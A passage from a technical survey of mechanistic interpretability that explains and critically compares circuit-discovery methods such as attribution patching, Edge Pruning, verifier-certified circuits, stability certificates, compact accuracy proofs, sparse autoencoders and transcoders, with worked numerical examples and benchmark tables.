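Attribution patching replaces the 30,000 experiments with a calculation. Suppose an edge runs from unit u to unit v. Let a_u be the output of u on the clean prompt and a′_u its output on the corrupted one, and let m be the metric as a function of a_v, the input to v. Patching the edge lowers the input to v by a_u − a′_u, so the exact effect is

m(a_v) − m(a_v − (a_u − a′_u))

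A first-order Taylor expansion treats m as a straight line with the slope it has at a_v, which gives

effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the difference a_u − a′_u for every unit. One backward pass (a run of backpropagation) gives the slope for every unit. The program then only has to multiply the difference by the slope for each edge. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that these three passes are enough however many edges the model has.

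The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the clean and the corrupted value. Suppose a neuron's whole input comes from a single edge, and that input is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table compares three such neurons, in each case using the neuron's output as the metric.

| Output for input a | Exact effect | Estimate from one slope | Estimate from five slopes |
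|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| ReLU(a − 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The second neuron's output rises with its input until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the neuron is saturated and its slope is zero, so the method scores the edge as irrelevant, although patching it would remove the entire output. The method overestimates the effect of patching the third neuron's edge, because that neuron's slope at 2 does not hold all the way down to 0.

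The last column uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean value, here 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The saturated neuron has a slope of 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the clean and corrupted values gives 0.8.

A program can choose these points by blending the two prompts at the model's input and letting the model compute everything else, which takes about five forward and five backward passes for five points. It can instead blend the activations at each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

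Blending at the input can find edges that exact patching misses. Suppose the two neurons in the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1 as the input changes from corrupted to clean. Their sum passes through the same five points as before, so each edge scores 0.4, compared with zero under exact patching.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), introduced, treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, called a mask. The edge then transmits

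z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts all the masks together, pushing as many as possible towards zero while keeping the masked model's predictions close to the original's. The program then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

This method, unlike attribution patching, accounts for which other edges are present. The masks can still settle on values that do not round cleanly to 0 or 1. In the OR gate, two masks of 0.5 give the correct output, as do masks of 1 and 0, and both pairs have the same total. Rounding both halves down breaks the gate, and rounding both up keeps an unnecessary edge. Edge Pruning penalises the number of masks above zero instead of their total, which favours keeping one edge fully and removing the other.

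The table gives the computation for a model with 30,000 edges and 12 layers. The times are based on 1,000 passes a second, as before, and on a backward pass taking as long as a forward pass.

| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Time for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive patching | 30,000 forward | 8 hours |
| ACDC | 30,000 forward, in sequence | 8 hours |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 seconds |
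| Integrated gradients, blended at the input | about 5 forward, 5 backward | 10 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, blended at each layer | about 60 forward, 60 backward | 2 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | about 2 forward, 1 backward per training step | 3 seconds for each time through the data |

Edge Pruning takes many training steps, so it is slower than attribution patching, but the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues report that, on 100,000 examples of one task, it was faster than earlier methods and found better circuits. On GPT-2 Small, its circuits were as faithful as those found by earlier methods but had less than half as many edges. Its main drawback is memory use. A transformer normally keeps a running sum of its units' outputs, but Edge Pruning has to store every output separately so that each edge can have its own mask.

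### Which methods do best

Mueller and colleagues compared methods by building circuits of many sizes from each and measuring their faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the right answer's score and the score of the answer to the corrupted prompt, and "empty" is the model with every edge patched. A circuit with f = 1 has the same m as the full model. The score in the table is the average distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The first task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, as in the earlier "Mary and John" example.

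| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exhaustive patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended at the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blended at each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
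| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory | Too much memory |

UGS (uniform gradient sampling), a relative of Edge Pruning, did not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor for the larger models, even with one example at a time. Integrated gradients blended at the input did best overall.

The poor result for exhaustive patching on Qwen is surprising, since the other methods only approximate what it measures. It also ranked edges worse than chance in a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, while the gradient methods ranked most of the true edges above the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it was so slow. They also point out that each edge's separate effect may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once, as in the OR gate.

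However, a low score is weak evidence about the smallest circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read. The score is an average over every circuit size from none of the model's edges to all of them, so circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of it. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges (up to 320 in GPT-2 Small) make up a hundredth. If a method's circuits below that size recovered nothing, its score would worsen by only 0.01.

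The benchmark's organisers then invited other teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and Edge Pruning. Another noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some examples and negative on others, so it recalculated the scores on random resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. It also chose the final edges by integer programming instead of greedy selection.

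The averaged method did well on a second score, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. On the name task in GPT-2 Small it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients blended at the input, but the team submitted no results for the two larger models. The method that dropped unstable edges matched or slightly beat the best earlier distances on several tasks. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B its distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching.

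Small differences between the old and new methods' scores mean little here because the scores may come from different test sets. Arad and colleagues present all of them as results on a private test set, but the figures for the older methods are identical to those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Most of these methods end by ranking the edges and keeping those above a cutoff. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a similar procedure for neurons finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, though perhaps only one. The procedure uses the same halving search as quasi-minimal patching, but removes neurons. It first puts the neurons in any order, such as by gradient score. The search starts with the full network, which works, and the network with every neuron removed, which fails. It narrows the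 range between them until the working and failing networks differ by one neuron, then returns the working network and that neuron.

Searching a million neurons takes 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and each test runs the network once on every given input. This is consistent with Adolfi and colleagues' total of roughly n log n steps for n neurons. If the search followed their wording literally, it would return to one end of the original sequence after each test, which could undo earlier progress. Halving works if the program keeps the nearest working and failing networks found so far.

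The starting point also needs care when the input and output neurons always stay, because the network may give the right output without any others, as the "exclusive or" network did on (1, 1). No circuit could then be smaller, so the search is unnecessary.

The network for Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan outputs 1 if at least three of its five pair neurons are active. Suppose we remove the person neurons first, in the order Dan, Cara, Ben, Ann, and then the pair neurons. Removing the first four neurons breaks the output, as does removing the first two, but removing only Dan's does not. These three tests show that the output breaks when Cara's neuron is also removed. The resulting circuit has ten neurons, although eight are enough, because it still contains the neurons for Ann–Dan and Ben–Dan, which do nothing once Dan's neuron is gone.

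The waste can be far greater in a network of a million neurons, where the procedure returns all but one of them if an essential neuron happens to come second in the order. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ranks quasi-minimality as the weakest of four kinds of minimality and gives an example with five nodes in which one node alone computes the whole function. All five still count as quasi-minimal, because removing that one node breaks the circuit.

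Adolfi and colleagues think existing search programs find circuits of this kind. Their view fits the gradient methods well, since ranking the edges and looking for the shortest list that still works is nearly the same procedure.

ACDC is harder to classify, since it tests every edge. But when removing one part can repair an output that removing another broke, as in the "exclusive or" network, a single pass can return a circuit that isn't even quasi-minimal. On (1, 1), a greedy search that starts with h₂ keeps it, because removing it alone changes the output. The search then removes h₁, which doesn't change the output. This leaves h₂ as the only middle neuron, even though it could now be removed without changing the output. If the search starts with h₁ instead, it correctly removes both. Repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed would fix this case, but would take more computation.

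### How much the circuits vary

The order of removal affects which quasi-minimal circuit a search finds, so different searches should return different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the circuits differ when the task stays the same. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the next token should be D. They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, added a mixed control group, and ran three searches per group on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

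The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the circuits also worked on the other bands' prompts. In all the models except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so the differences between bands may not mean that the models handle rare and common tokens differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and they recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

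To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests detected the difference in these models. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed an advantage of up to one or two percentage points, and they did not cover differences between individual features within a component.

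The same experiments show that a circuit can easily seem better than it is. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected any of them. This raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Someone who reports a circuit of 100 edges may therefore have tested a much larger one.

Differences between circuits can accompany differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the over 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in the number of digits in each operand. The edge rankings formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although order should not matter in addition. The model's accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage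 points between some kinds of problem that differed only in the order of the two lengths.

Sun takes this as a sign that the model adds inconsistently. The difference in accuracy makes that more plausible than the rankings alone would. But given the Pythia results, the natural next test is to run each group's circuit on the other groups' problems.

### The largest models searched

Bhaskar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACDC could not handle models with billions of parameters, and the largest Pythia model in the 2026 experiments has only slightly more than one billion. Gradient estimates are routine in the benchmark for models with 8 billion parameters.

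Edge Pruning has scaled further, to Code Llama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. If that model ran ten forward passes a second, patching each edge in turn for a single pair of prompts would take four and a half days. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to study how the model handles expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They searched for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with worked examples. Each circuit had about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,500, and matched the model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit also worked well with the other kind of prompt.

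Even a circuit of 1,500 edges was hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only parts of it, such as two attention heads that seem to work together to compute the value of an "and" or "or" expression, and they say this explanation needs further tests.

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim to have extracted circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters. They search among learned features instead of heads and layers, group related features, and use a second neural network to decide which groups to examine. They report that their circuits for modular arithmetic, which had 49 to 347 nodes, preserved 91% of the models' performance. They also report that ACDC ran out of memory on models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

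Their method leaves out attention heads, which other circuit studies have found essential for tasks like choosing the right name. They say the method reduces the search from 2ⁿ steps to about n² log n. Their proof counts the steps of the guided search but does not show that the search finds a smallest circuit, so it does not conflict with the hardness results.

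## Circuits and explanations with proofs

The search programs in the previous section test each circuit only on example prompts. A proof can show that a circuit matches its network on every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. But proofs take far more computation. In the first experiments below, searches that proved each step took 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as searches that tested each step on three pictures. The researcher also chooses the region and how much disagreement to allow, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region or guarantee closer agreement within it.

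### Comparing a circuit with its network

Verifiers normally check one network, but comparing a circuit with its network involves two. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan combine them into one. They copy the network, fix every unit outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and feed the same input to both. The verifier then tries to prove that

|network(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ

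for every input z whose values all lie within ε of one of the given examples. Here network(z) and circuit(z) are the two scores for the correct answer, and δ is the permitted difference.

The "exclusive or" network from the first section has the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5. If we remove h₂, the circuit's score is h₁ − 0.5, so the two scores differ by 2h₂. On the input (1, 0), h₂ is zero, so the scores match exactly and the circuit passes an ordinary test. If each input value can change by 0.1, x₁ + x₂ can reach 1.2 and the scores can differ by 0.4. If each can change by 0.3, the sum can reach 1.6. At that sum, the scores differ by 1.2, and the network outputs 0 while the circuit outputs 1. If the scores may differ by at most δ = 0.5, a verifier would certify the circuit for input changes of up to ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.3.

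Zero is an arbitrary value for the removed units, so Hadad and colleagues also offer a patching guarantee. The circuit runs on the original example, while the removed units take the activations they would have on an input from a region around that example. The verifier tries to prove that, for every input in the region, the circuit's score stays within δ of the full network's score on the original example. For this check, the full network processes the varying input and passes the removed units' activations to a copy that runs the circuit.

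The patching guarantee becomes easier to meet as the region shrinks. If the region contained only the example, the removed units would keep their normal activations, and even an empty circuit would meet the guarantee. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the certified circuits had 23 units on average when pixels could change by 0.05, and 11 when they could change by 0.005. A circuit certified over a narrow region can therefore leave out units the behaviour depends on.

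### Searching with a verifier

The search is greedy, like ACDC, but it removes a unit only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 verification competition, and limited its case splitting to 45 seconds per query. They compared this search with one that only tested the circuit on the examples. The examples were three pictures with the same label or, for the taxiing network, three runway pictures. Both searches set removed units to zero. The units were neurons in the digit network and filters in the other networks. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same small pattern at different places in a picture.

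| Network | Units | Average time, tested / proved | Average circuit size, tested / proved | Tested circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 72 | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |

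All the proved circuits held throughout the region, because the search accepted only removals that kept the guarantee. They were 2% to 26% larger than the tested circuits. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of proofs, because the search that relied on testing never tried an altered picture. Trying a few thousand small changes to each picture, or using backpropagation to look for damaging ones, might have closed much of the gap in robustness with a fraction of the computation the proofs needed.

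The regions are also small. In the digit network, the table's results cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. When Hadad and colleagues allowed 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 29 of the 34 units, which is hardly simpler than the network. Keeping the correct label's score within the permitted 2 points also does not guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same label.

### Proving that a certified circuit is small

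A greedy search can stop too early when removing one unit would repair the damage from removing another. This cannot happen if the guarantee is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that meets it still meets it after units are added. Suppose the search ended with a circuit that contained a smaller working one. When the search tested a unit outside the smaller one, the remaining units included the whole smaller circuit, so they would have met the guarantee and the search would have removed the unit. One pass is therefore enough to find a minimal circuit.

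Hadad and colleagues prove that a guarantee is monotonic if it covers both inputs and patching, the patching region includes the input region, and every mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs on a single input. The "exclusive or" network fails the last condition because h₁ = 0 occurs on (0, 0) and h₂ = 1 occurs on (1, 1), but no input produces both. Neurons that receive the same inputs usually vary together, so I expect few trained networks to meet this condition exactly.

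With a monotonic guarantee, a verifier can also help find a minimum circuit. The method looks for blocking sets, which are groups of units from which every working circuit must include at least one. A group is a blocking set if removing it from the whole network breaks the guarantee. Suppose {a}, {b, c} and {c, d} are blocking sets. The smallest selection that includes a unit from each is {a, c}, so every working circuit has at least two units. If the verifier certifies {a, c}, it is a minimum circuit.

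The digit network has 6,579 groups of one, two or three units. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, testing them all could take 55 hours on one processor, or about four hours on the 14 that Hadad and colleagues used. For some pictures, the greedy search found a circuit whose size equalled the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could exist if the guarantee was monotonic.

### Certifying that a search is stable

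A proof about one circuit does not show whether the search would have found the same circuit from slightly different examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by repeating the search on random parts of the example set:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and run any circuit search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (a unit or an edge) is in the circuit.
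3. Include a component if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, with 99.9% statistical confidence for all the decisions together. Exclude it if the rate is below 1 − τ.
4. Leave out the components in between as undecided.

A changed example can affect a run only if the run keeps it. If someone changes r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, so a component's inclusion rate can shift by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ stays in a majority of runs as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. Solving for r gives the number of changes that the certificate covers:

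r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. A single change can lower an inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after any r changes to the dataset, but their proof shows only that no component's majority verdict flips. Suppose a search omits a neuron whenever one odd picture is among the examples it is given. If the dataset lacks that picture, the neuron is in every circuit found. If the picture replaces another example in the dataset, the neuron might be in only 60% of the circuits, still a majority but below the 95% threshold. The procedure would then label the neuron undecided and drop it from the certified circuit.

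The method adds little computation when the search scores each example separately, because a program can save these scores and combine them differently for each run. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate channels, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single search.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using integrated gradients to score the model's 32,491 edges. On the task of choosing the right name, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to answer every test prompt correctly, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. On a task about years, it needed 1% instead of 4%. The certificates for language tasks covered between 8 and 59 changes. To cover 59, each run deleted each of the 100 prompts with 99% probability. This leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of the runs, so the result depends on what the search returns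 for an empty set.

The image results are weaker than they look. Certified circuits for single ImageNet classes labelled 95% of their pictures correctly with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% and the full network reached 78%. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. On photographs selected to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. Circuits that differ so much from the network are not faithful to it, however stable they are. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits scored within about two percentage points of each other.

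The guarantees from the two projects are independent. A search that returned the same 100 edges for every example set would be perfectly stable even if those edges had nothing to do with the behaviour. A verified circuit may match the network throughout a region but be one of many that do, so the search may return a different one when the examples change. A researcher could seek both guarantees, but only the stability certificate is currently practical for a language model.

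### Proving a network's accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use proofs to measure how well somebody understands a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

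The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but is impossible to run for longer sequences. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. A number three larger than another therefore gets about 41 times as much attention, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

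Attention computes a weighted average, so the model's result for a sequence such as (5, 20, 9, 12) lies between its results for simpler sequences such as (5, 20, 5, 12) and (9, 20, 9, 12), which have the same maximum, 20, and the same last number, 12. If the model is right on all the sequences that keep the same maximum and last number and contain at most one other value from the original, it must be right on the original too. A proof that uses this fact has to consider at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three numbers, with a few cases for each. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof.

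Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They assume the worst case for everything else, so they don't have to list combinations of three numbers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
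| Sub-cubic, without a correction for linked terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence and loses less than five percentage points. The advantage grows with sequence length. Checking every sequence of ten numbers would require running about 10¹⁸ cases, but the cubic proof would take about six times as much computation as it does for sequences of four.

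Sampling is still the better way to measure accuracy alone. A test on 10,000 random sequences would estimate it to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The proofs are more useful for grading explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. An inaccurate explanation gives a loose bound, and a vague one leaves more cases to check. Among the 151 models, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for those that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely.

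### How unexplained parts loosen a bound

A proof has to allow for the worst behaviour of any part that it does not explain. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms, A and B, which both depend on the same number in the sequence:

| Number | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Large | −4 | 6 | 2 |

The lead is always 2, so the model is always right. But a proof that takes the worst value of each term separately gets −4 − 4 = −8 and cannot show that the model is ever right. The correction in the previous table handles such cases by moving the average of B into A for each number before taking the worst case, which keeps the linked values together. This raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

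The correction works because the researchers knew which terms were linked. Errors without a known structure are harder to bound. If 1,000 independent errors of 0.01 can each be positive or negative, their total is typically around 0.3, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for 10. In the transformers, a one-dimensional approximation captured nearly all of the attention pattern. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind that pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suggest giving up certainty and treating such errors as typical instead of worst-case, as the Alignment Research Center does in its mechanistic estimates.

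### Larger networks

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

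K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the error bound is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.4 after the second, 1.3 after the third and 4.0 after the fourth.

Part of the new error comes from treating each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's input on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this to 80% but increased the error in reproducing the activations by 20%. The method gives meaningful bounds within one MLP layer, but for the whole model they are still too loose to prove anything. The same paper reports that Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) obtained tighter bounds for networks that perform group operations, a generalisation of addition, by using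 a more detailed explanation in a proof of the same length.

A developer can also change the model to make it easier to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed the normalisation steps from a model the size of GPT-2, which made its predictions slightly worse, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. A solver could then verify a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit extracted from the unaltered heads was exact only when it kept all 144. Somani stresses that the proofs apply to the altered model, not the original.

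| Approach | Largest network | What blocks larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits checked by a verifier | Image classifier with 72 filters | Every removal needs a proof, and verifiers struggle with transformers |
| Stability certificates | ResNet-101, a vision transformer and GPT-2 Small | Covering more changes takes more examples; larger language models are untested |
| Compact proofs of accuracy | Transformer with one layer and no MLP | Unexplained errors add up, and people write the proofs by hand |
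| Proofs from crosscoders | One MLP layer at a time in a 33-million-parameter model | Error bounds multiply from layer to layer |
| Models altered for verification | Altered model the size of GPT-2 | Proofs do not carry over to the original model |

In the 72-filter network, the search took about 41 seconds per filter, close to the time limit for a query. At that rate, one pass through the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small would take over two weeks for a single circuit. The actual time would be much longer, because verifiers perform poorly even on tiny transformers.

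Proofs may scale better if they establish something narrower than the faithfulness of a whole circuit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed on one input, such as a head attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and tries to prove that it persists under small changes to that input. Tracking the set of possible activations layer by layer became unmanageable after a single layer. The method instead makes one linear approximation of the whole stack of layers around the original input and bounds the error. The paper claims that this works on pretrained transformers.

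## Trained tools that spread the cost over many questions

A verifier that has certified one circuit has to start again for the next. Researchers can instead pay for one large computation in advance to make each later question cheap. Let A be the advance cost, c₀ the cost of answering a question without the tool, and c₁ the cost with it. The tool pays for itself after N questions:

N = A / (c₀ − c₁)

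If c₁ is as large as c₀, the tool never saves any computation, though it may still answer questions that other methods cannot.

Google DeepMind faced a simple version of this choice when it built interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 language models. It trained each tool on billions of activations, which it could either store or generate again for every tool. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. If generating them costs 1 unit, then A is 0.1, c₀ is 1 and c₁ is close to zero, so storage saves money the first time anyone reuses the data. The data for training five tools on the same activations costs about 1.1 units instead of 5.

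### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations at one place in a network into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each number stands for something a person can recognise, whereas the explanations that the Alignment Research Center seeks only have to be usable by an algorithm.

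If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes a list of features f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction in which one feature changes the activations. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises a long explanation.

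Suppose two neurons have the activations (3, 4), and the SAE has a feature for French with direction (1, 0), one for law with direction (0, 1), and one for French law with direction (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly as 3 × French + 4 × law, or as 5 × French law. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active feature, the total penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the second. But if later layers use French and law separately, the second description hides how the network works. Other researchers have found this kind of false combination in toy models, and Lieberum and colleagues list it among the open problems.

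Finding the fewest directions from a given set that combine to represent an activation is NP-hard in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this search by learning a fast approximate rule for choosing directions. Running a wide SAE on Gemma 2 9B adds roughly a tenth to the computation of a forward pass.

Training these tools takes a lot of computation and storage before they can answer any questions. Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them all took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 22 petabytes of disk. A single SAE takes much less computation. At the published speed of 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, an SAE with 131,000 features would process 8 billion tokens in about a day on eight of Google's chips. For the successor, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models,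 Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and the first suite took at least a fifth of that, or 6 × 10²². A forward pass of Gemma 2 9B on a 100-token prompt takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. If the suite replaced 30,000 patching experiments per question, it would save more computation than it took to train after about a million questions. If it replaced attribution patching, which takes only three passes, it would save almost none. The main argument for SAEs is therefore that their answers are easier to read.

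### Whether the features are true of the network

Researchers measure the error by replacing x with x̂ in the network and recording how much worse its predictions become. Lieberum and colleagues found that predictions worsened more when they replaced the running sum that connects the layers than when they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer. Predictions worsened least on mathematics problems and most on a multilingual collection of parliamentary speeches, probably because the SAEs had learned mostly from English text. Wider SAEs reconstruct the activations better but sometimes split a general feature into several specialised ones.

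A good reconstruction does not show that the features have the right labels. Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature from examples, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), these scores fail to separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A feature can therefore have a convincing label in a network that has learned nothing. SAE features can also change with the random starting point of training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known failure. Changing a feature in the original network and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour is a stronger test, but researchers have to repeat it for each feature and each behaviour.

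### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes activations at one place but not how the network computes them. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer instead. It receives the layer's input x and minimises the distance between its own output and the layer's output y, again with few active features:

‖y − ŷ(x)‖² + a penalty for active features

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only have to represent what a linear map cannot.

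Features in different layers now connect linearly if we hold the attention pattern fixed. Suppose an earlier feature has the value 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, 1), and a later feature reads its input with the weights (2, 1). The earlier feature contributes 2 × (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 4 to the later one. These contributions add up exactly, and nobody has to run a separate experiment for each connection. An attribution graph collects the contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output, and drops the small ones.

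However, they add up exactly only in the substitute model. The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as extra, unexplained nodes, and because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The Anthropic researchers who developed the method wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked parts of the graphs by changing features in the original model.

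A network can spread one feature over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer would count that feature several times. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. In a model with 26 layers, this makes 351 pairs of reading and writing layers instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues used the sparsity of the features to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

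### Models that answer questions about activations

LatentQA and its larger successors, Activation Oracles, train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) summarises this work. The oracle receives recorded activations and a question, and training raises the probability of the correct answer. This requires examples with known answers, which researchers can get by writing the prompts that produce the activations.

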